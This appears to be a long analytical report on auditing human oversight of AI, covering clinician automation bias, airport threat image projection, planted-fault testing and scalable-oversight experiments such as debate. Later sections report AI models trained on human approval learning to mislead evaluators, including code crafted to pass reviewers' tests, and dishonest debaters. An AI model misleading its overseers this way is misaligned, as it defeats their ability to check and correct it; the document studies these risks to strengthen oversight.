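Bauer cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians as an example of the EU AI Act's clause on automation bias failing to prevent that bias. Each clinician diagnosed 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, once with AI advice and once without. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. They made 290 errors with AI advice. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician diagnosed the scan correctly without it.

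That 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained, so it could rise even while the AI made doctors safer. The AI's advice corrected 833 answers, more than six times as many as it made wrong. An auditor could also calculate the rates they would want from the study's counts.

| Answer without AI | AI's advice | Share of all readings | What happened with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 7.0% | 24% became wrong |
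| Wrong | Right | 10.7% | 97% became right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | 38% became right |
| Right | Right | 80.2% | 0.4% became wrong |

Wrong advice therefore seems to have misled clinicians about a quarter of the time, but some of the 24% would presumably have gone wrong without the AI. In the third row, more than a third of wrong answers became right even though the AI's advice was also wrong, so clinicians must often have changed their minds about hard scans for other reasons. An auditor can correct for this by giving some doctors a second look with no advice. If 24% of right answers turn wrong after bad advice and 8% after a second look alone, the advice accounts for 16 percentage points.

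The same problem can make an AI look more helpful than it is. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again on the same day with a language model's suggestions. Considering a case a second time might improve a diagnosis even without the model.

A trial with a more recent model followed the design closely. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. The 53 in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one 25.4% of the time before the advice and 57.5% after it, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI.

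The team reports that only 1 of 69 right answers (1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 appear to include every answer that was right at first, even those that GPT-5 then confirmed. If GPT-5 was wrong on about 23% of these cases, as it was overall, doctors received wrong advice on only about 16 of them. One in 16 is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 30%, so the trial doesn't establish whether these doctors resisted wrong advice better than the clinicians reading knee scans.

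The AI group's first answers, given before they saw any advice, were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group that had no AI. Chance may explain part of the gap, but participants may also have put less work into an answer they expected to revise. If so, an auditor who used first answers to measure unaided skill would underestimate the doctors and overestimate the AI's help. Measuring unaided skill in a separate group that never receives advice avoids this problem.

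The auditor should also record the AI's final advice before the doctor answers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which some clinicians entered their own diagnoses before a custom version of GPT-4 produced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The clinician's diagnoses had apparently influenced the AI's list. A doctor who sees such a list may mistake it for independent confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own diagnoses.

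Finally, doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's reading may be more reluctant to abandon it, whether it is right or wrong. If a hospital's doctors normally see the AI's reading straight away, the auditor should also test some of them that way, as in the experiment with two groups of exam markers. Otherwise the auditor may find little automation bias because the test has removed the conditions that produce it.

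### When a human check lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. A doctor checks every reading and has the final say. The doctor corrects 10 of the 50 errors but also overrides 20 correct readings. The final readings then include 40 of the AI's errors and 20 new ones, so accuracy falls to 94%.

This doctor can, to some extent, tell the AI's wrong readings from its right ones. The doctor overrides 10 of the 50 wrong readings, a hit rate of 20%, and 20 of the 950 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The doctor is therefore almost ten times as likely to override a wrong reading as a right one, and d′ is about 1.2. But as with the exam markers, even rare false alarms can outnumber the hits when the AI is usually right. At these rates, the doctor would improve accuracy only if the AI got more than about 9.5% of scans wrong.

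A duty to keep a human check requires a hospital to leave the final say with the doctor, which conflicts with a duty to maximise accuracy if the doctor's overrides make readings less accurate overall. An auditor could find that the doctor has the authority, training and time to override the AI, and also that patients would get more correct readings if the doctor never overrode it.

The conflict depends partly on how much harm the errors do. If the 10 errors the doctor caught were missed cancers and the 20 the doctor introduced were unnecessary follow-up appointments, most patients would want the doctor to keep checking the AI. The check is worth having whenever the average caught error would have done more than twice as much harm as the average new one. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so whoever writes a duty to maximise it has to decide whether the law should too.

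The hospital could also change what an override does. Suppose the doctor objects to 30 AI readings, and the hospital sends those 30 scans to a specialist, who reads 27 of them correctly. Then 43 errors remain, and accuracy rises to 95.7%. The doctor can still stop any AI reading from taking effect, but the specialist decides what replaces it. This works only while the hospital can find a specialist who is good at reading the scans on which the doctor and the AI disagree.

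A check that slightly lowers accuracy may still be worth keeping in case the AI gets worse. Suppose a faulty update made the AI wrong on 200 scans in 1,000, and the doctor still caught the same share of its errors and wrongly changed the same share of its correct readings. The doctor would catch 40 errors and add about 17, raising accuracy from 80% to 82.3%. A hospital could get similar protection by having experts re-read a random sample of scans every week, which might lower accuracy less when the AI is working normally.

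The worked example is invented, but the pattern is common in experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people alone beat the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone beat people.

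Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a growing capability gap weakens oversight in two ways, because the overseer has fewer AI errors to find and is worse at identifying them.

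More recent systems have not changed the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies of generative AI, covers 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. Results vary a lot around these averages. In the study of knee scans, the AI was right on about 91% of readings, but clinicians using it reached 96.4%, better than either the AI or clinicians alone.

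Trials of diagnosis show how large the loss can be. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Bentegeac and colleagues report that access to the model made no significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than either group. In their own trial, GPT-5 alone was right on 77.1% of cases, and doctors advised by it were right on 57.5%. The doctors rarely followed bad advice, but they did not adopt GPT-5's advice in 93 of the 178 cases where they had been wrong and it was right.

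This evidence is weak support for removing doctors from real clinics. Written cases come with the relevant facts already collected and usually have one diagnosis, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom. But the evidence does suggest that an auditor who looks only for automation bias could miss doctors who rely too little on the AI.

A trial of breast screening in Sweden provides much stronger evidence from real care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who were randomly assigned either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and helped them detect cancers.

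| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The increase in cancers found is statistically significant, but the difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The AI-supported arrangement found more cancers and reduced the radiologists' workload by using fewer human readings. A law requiring two human readers for every scan would have ruled out this better arrangement.

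The trial and the experiments with planted errors measured different things, so their results do not conflict. The trial's 80.5% is the share of cancers that the radiologists and the AI found together. Readers cannot calculate from the published percentages how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors. The radiologists could have accepted most of the AI's mistakes and still found more cancers because the AI drew their attention to tumours they would have missed. The trial also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. The Swedish programme has good evidence that its arrangement works for patients, but an auditor of a duty of human control would still have to test the radiologists with known AI errors.

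### Detection rates when the AI is off

A doctor may also become worse at the task after working with an AI, and so a weaker overseer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the team could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after it was introduced.

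Before the AI was introduced, the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done with the AI switched off, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

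The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more hurried, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients differed too, although the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the fall may have been mostly among less dangerous growths.

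It is also debatable whether the endoscopists lost skill. Three months seems a short time for someone with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI may make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it, and they cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected AI support. If the problem is inattention, a reminder may be enough, but lost skill requires practice.

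The timing of the baseline matters as much. Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the AI and 22.4% without it. An auditor who arrives after installation can compare only the last two rates, which suggest that the AI helped by 2.9 points. Yet the rate with the AI was 3.1 points lower than before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Hospitals should therefore measure their doctors' performance without AI before installing it and repeat the test at intervals, ideally alongside a similar hospital that has not adopted the system.

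### Evidence for the remedies

Making doctors feel accountable for their decisions is a popular proposal, but little clinical evidence supports it. Dratsch recommends it in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but the mammography experiment did not test it. Accountability could also make doctors defer to the AI more if they expect more blame for overriding a correct AI than for accepting a wrong one. A hospital that relies on accountability should find out which of these mistakes its doctors fear more.

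Training alone has been a disappointing safeguard. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Before the study of knee scans, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

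Practice with feedback looks more promising than warnings. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies where participants learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants received this feedback and worse results when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences among the studies may explain the results. But it makes sense that people learn when to believe an explanation by finding out which ones were wrong.

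AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which explanations alone did little to help clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw only the predictions. It was 63.9% when the AI also explained them, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The remedy closest to the audit design is to delay the AI's advice until the doctor has answered. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better. This is evidence against delay, at least when the AI is good, as this one was,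 scoring nearly 90% alone. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial could not show whether delay protects doctors when the advice is wrong.

Warnings about specific cases have the best direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on three other language models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

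The traffic light moves part of the checking from the physician to three other models. That may be sensible, but if all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning. An auditor should therefore test physicians on errors that the warning system misses and score those cases separately.

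## Airport baggage screeners tested with planted threats

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary shifts for years at a time, whereas most of the medical evidence on wrong AI advice comes from experiments lasting a few sessions. The airport tests use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Because the screener has no AI advice, TIP measures vigilance and skill, not the automation bias that doctors showed.

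### How threat image projection works

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport whose software added a fictional threat to 2.9% of cabin bags. Screeners who suspect a prohibited item press a button, and the system immediately tells them whether it had planted a threat. If it had, the screeners check the bag again without the fictional item. If not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosive.

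*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* sets out how threat image projection (TIP) must work. Screeners get no warning before a fictional threat appears, but they get a message after a hit, a miss or a false alarm. Each screener logs in under a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months, twice the minimum for logs under Article 26 of the AI Act. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. Only authorised people may change the settings, which makes it harder for a supervisor to secretly make the test easier.

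The European Commission's consolidated text of the regulation (2023) requires every X-ray screener to be evaluated at the end of each six-month period. Screeners must also keep training, either through TIP or through six hours of classroom or computer training every six months. TIP counts if the library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. EU law therefore makes regular evaluation compulsory but continuous testing optional. It is stricter about sniffer dogs, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) requires training "on a continuous random basis" that measures how well each working dog detects explosives.

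The evaluation must identify a screener's weaknesses and shape further training. Buser and colleagues report that screeners who score below a set threshold often have to take remedial training and recertify before they return to work, and that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. All X-ray screeners must recertify at least every three years. Those who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their security entitlements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required the image test to include images of varying difficulty since January 2026. It also requires any outside institute that certifies screeners to be independent of the companies that employ them.

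Airports outside the EU use TIP too. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the images approved for aviation equipment.

A regulator could write most of these rules for people who oversee AI, because individual logins, stored results, six-monthly evaluations and independent certifiers do not depend on what the overseer is checking. The library of faults is the difficult part.

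### What a screener's score means

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They first asked how many threats a screener must see before the score means much, since some images are far easier than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. It reached 0.7, enough for a rough comparison of groups, after about 100 planted threats per screener. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

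r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Doubling the test from 100 threats to 200 therefore raises its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82, but reaching 0.9 takes nearly 400.

Reliability also fell as the test became easier. Over the four years, the average hit rate rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 planted threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the pictures. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

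The airport also had people try to smuggle real prohibited items through its checkpoints. Screeners caught 79% of the items in nearly 1,200 of these covert tests. The odds of catching an item rose by almost half for each standard deviation in a screener's TIP score. But hit rates were lower in the covert tests than on planted images, so TIP is better at ranking screeners than at predicting what share of real threats they will catch. Screeners at this airport also changed position about every 20 minutes, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well someone who approves code all day would perform.

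The lack of a false-alarm rate is a serious gap in the airport's records. The software counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but many of those rejections were correct because the bag contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′, which measures how well a screener tells threats from harmless bags. If two screeners both catch 90% of threats, but one flags 5% of harmless bags and the other 30%, their d′ scores are 2.9 and 1.8, even though both would get the same TIP score. An airport could find the difference by planting complete images of harmless bags among the threats, and an auditor of AI oversight could plant outputs known to be sound.

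### How many errors to plant

If an overseer misses a share f of faults, the chance that n planted errors will reveal at least one miss is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An overseer who misses 5% of errors has a 95.2% chance of missing at least one of 59 planted errors. If an overseer catches all 59, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the overseer's miss rate is below about 5%. The table lists the fewest planted errors needed to test for other limits.

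| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if the overseer misses none | Errors needed if the overseer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the number of planted errors and the permitted misses in advance. Otherwise a company could keep testing until a reviewer had a lucky run. Even if 40 reviewers each miss 5% of errors on average, about two of them will catch all 59 by luck. Good reviewers can also fail by chance, since someone who misses only 1% of errors on average has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. The same formula applies when an auditor samples AI-written research for interviews.

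The formula assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which is doubtful. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In one condition, they missed a target both times on 17.8% of displays, which is more than chance would explain, because some targets are hard for a given person to see.

This can make a test much weaker than it looks. If the 59 planted errors were variations on six kinds of fault, and a reviewer either always caught a given kind or always missed it, the auditor would have run only six independent trials. Even if the six kinds were a fair sample, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above 39%. Ten more copies of a familiar fault would add almost nothing to the test, so the auditor would learn much more from ten new kinds.

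### The rarity effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when threats appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game in which players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

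Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that making targets rare typically reduces false alarms as well as hits. This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and stop searching sooner. A screener could go from catching 90% of threats and flagging 10% of harmless bags to catching 70% and flagging 2%. Their d′ would stay at about 2.6, but their miss rate would triple. An auditor therefore needs the hit rate at a realistic frequency of faults, as well as d′.

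If a reviewer normally sees one faulty output in a thousand, an audit in which a fifth of the outputs are faulty will probably overstate how well the reviewer catches faults in ordinary work. Spreading planted errors thinly through ordinary work is more realistic, but it takes time. If a reviewer checks 2,000 outputs a month and the auditor alters 3% of them, the reviewer will see 60 planted errors, enough to run the 59-error test every month. If the auditor alters only one in a thousand, the same test will take two and a half years.

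If errors are planted in 3% of outputs, a reviewer who used to see two real faults a month now sees 62, nearly all planted. TIP is partly meant to keep screeners alert in this way, but the evidence that it would help them find rare faults is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. Mixing in common targets did not help people find the rare ones. The only remedy that worked was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no higher sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

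An extra false alarm at an airport usually means a bag search and a few minutes' delay. A reviewer who rejects a sound security fix may leave customers exposed for days, so a company should count false alarms before it decides that planting faults often is worthwhile. It should also keep planting faults after the audit, because a score from months with 62 faults is poor evidence about performance in months with two.

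### When the system is more skilled than the tester

Planted errors measure a reviewer's vigilance only against faults that somebody knew how to make. Airport testers know what a gun looks like, and someone testing the reviewer of the ZIP fix could likewise remove the path check or make it compare only the start of the folder's name. But a model much better at security than the tester might create a weakness that appears only when two apparently sound fixes interact, and the tester cannot plant that fault without first thinking of it.

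Practice on planted faults could even draw reviewers' attention away from other faults. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people looking for two kinds of target missed more of the rarer kind. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects they had learned and for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. When both kinds were equally common, people still missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects, so rarity explains only part of the gap. A reviewer who has seen many planted path errors may similarly know those errors well and all others only as "something wrong with the code". But these experiments used simple visual searches, and reviewing code involves much more reasoning.

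Let m be the miss rate for the kinds of fault that the auditor planted, m′ the miss rate for all other kinds, and u the share of real faults that belong to those other kinds. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − u) × m + u × m′

If overseers miss 5% of errors like the planted ones (m), and 30% of real errors are of other kinds (u), the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, because the test does not measure how often overseers miss those other kinds (m′). Planting thousands more errors of the same kinds would not narrow that range. A more capable model may well increase u, which the auditor usually does not know.

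**Errors discovered later** can add some of the missing kinds to the test. Airports already do something similar in one permitted form of computer training, which combines the planted images that screeners miss most often with images of recently captured threats. A software company could save every approved fix that an attacker later broke, and plant the same weakness in new code. These would be real faults that a model made and a reviewer missed. But the collection would contain only faults that somebody eventually found, and many would come from older models.

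The auditor can roughly estimate how many faults remain hidden in a batch of fixes by having two teams search it separately. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five are still hidden. This assumes that a fault one team misses is no harder for the other to find. Faults too difficult for either team break that assumption, so the true number is probably higher.

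**An equally capable model** could write faults that the tester would never think of. The auditor could require it to demonstrate each one, for example with an archive that writes a file outside the "uploads" folder. If the archive does this with the altered fix but not with the original, the auditor knows the fault is real without understanding the code. Some faults have no simple demonstration. The model also cannot plant a fault it does not recognise, so two models with the same blind spot would leave that fault untested. If a company's own model writes the test, it might choose faults that are easy to catch, and the auditor would struggle to notice this.

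**Grading faults by difficulty** lets an auditor see how hard faults must be before a reviewer starts to miss them. The auditor could give each fault to a panel of specialists with plenty of time and grade it by how many of them find it. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, the odds of catching an item were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest. The invented figures below show why a single average hit rate can mislead when a company changes models.

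| Difficulty | Reviewer's hit rate | Share of the old model's faults | Share of the new model's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The reviewer catches 84% of the old model's faults but only 58% of the new model's, despite being just as careful and skilled. The new model may still be safer if it makes far fewer faults overall. An auditor who keeps the results for each grade can recalculate the average as the mix of faults changes, but must find faults to estimate the new mix. Faults that no specialist can find are never graded. If a reviewer catches only 30% of the hardest faults that specialists can recognise, the auditor has little reason to expect a better result on the ungraded ones.

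## Experiments in which people judge models that know more than they do

Planted faults test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody could think of. Experiments on scalable oversight often avoid this limit by using the model's own mistakes on questions that experts have already answered.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra proposed an experiment design called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between the users' and the experts'. The non-expert users can question the model however they like, and the experts only grade the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from more research than any doctor has, but also from a great deal of false information.

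*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first demonstration. Participants answered specialist exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions about 5,000-word stories with only five minutes for each. They could chat with an early Anthropic assistant. Every question had four options, and the researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

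| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores, but each task had only four participants. The team excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person outscored the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which rarely happens in real oversight. On the exam questions, the model's help raised participants' accuracy by 18 percentage points and their average confidence by 26.

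It is also unclear how much the participants judged the model's answers. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. It suggests that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation supports this. If people who scored 57.2% alone knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, and the model was right on 57.2% of the questions they didn't know, this strategy would score about 76%, close to the participants' 75.4%. An overseer could therefore beat the model without being able to tell when it is wrong, but would lose that advantage once the model knew everything the overseer knew.

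### Debate and consultancy

In debate, a safety method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If one model defended the ZIP fix, for example, the other might try to build an archive that gets past it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can only question the model.

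Two early studies had judges answer questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software verified. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared human debaters with GPT-4. The 19 people recruited for the study came mostly from a university debating team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and tested both human and model judges.

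| Study | Judges | Debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Language models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The benefit vanished with GPT-4 in the earlier study partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were wrong 13% of the time when it did so, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, whereas making debaters more persuasive raised it. The result for debaters is encouraging for oversight of more capable models, but it depended on the verified quotations. Without them, the team acknowledges, a dishonest debater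 could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their judges were all language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. On the three tasks where the judge could not see a source text, judges generally did better with debate than without help. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, debate gave little or no advantage. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this is a weak test because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

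The team also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to real use. A lone consultant convinced the judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, a judge who always agreed with the model's own choice would have been right 84% of the time.

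### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Those debaters are now several generations old, and newer experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had opinions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs from 63.4% to 55.9%.

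*Confirmation bias* tested simpler ways to help people judge a model's answers. In one study, 192 participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

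In the most recent experiment, 507 people judged a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate and picked again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

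The improvement is statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with that many, a score of 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debates may have corrected mistaken beliefs without teaching people enough to judge the question well.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.9% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could be due to chance. People would apparently have done much better by asking either model than by judging the debates themselves. Debate may still be useful if nobody trusts those models, but reporting only the human improvement would leave out this comparison.

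Weighting the votes of several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. If a company uses a review committee, the auditor should record each member's verdict before the committee discusses the case.

### Answers trained to win approval

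Companies often train models by having people rate outputs and rewarding the model for high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the method can reward a model for being persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the outputs of small models before and after this training. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and students had ten for each program.

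| Task and source of rewards | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simulated approval | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. The share of faulty programs that the students caught fell from about 70% to 52%, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model had learned to write tangled code that passed the few simple tests a reviewer was likely to try. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests, as a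 substitute for human approval, but real people made the judgements in the table.

There seems to be no direct replication of the study by Wen and colleagues. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports related evidence that training on human feedback made evaluators much more satisfied but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. Wen and colleagues used models that were small by current standards, and their evaluators worked under tight time limits. Longer reviews might catch more, but a stronger model might also learn subtler ways to mislead.

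An auditor should ask whether the company trains its model on its overseers' approvals. If so, the model could learn which faults those overseers miss, and the share of faults they caught last quarter would reveal little about how well they can check this quarter's model. The auditor should test them on mistakes the current model made on its own, because faults the auditor writes haven't been shaped by that training and wouldn't reveal the problem.

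### Verifying an answer without understanding how the model produced it

Debate judges can be misled because they weigh arguments. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person could instead rely on a series of small checks, without following the whole argument or seeing inside the model. They adapt the computer science theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful and possibly dishonest prover.

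The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay fixed during the review. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. The person must also have a known minimum chance of carrying out the check correctly, even if the model presents the evidence confusingly. Finally, the person needs enough time to accumulate the evidence. If a correctly performed check exposes a false claim with probability at least s, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c, then

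chance that a false claim passes n checks ≤ (1 − c × s)ⁿ

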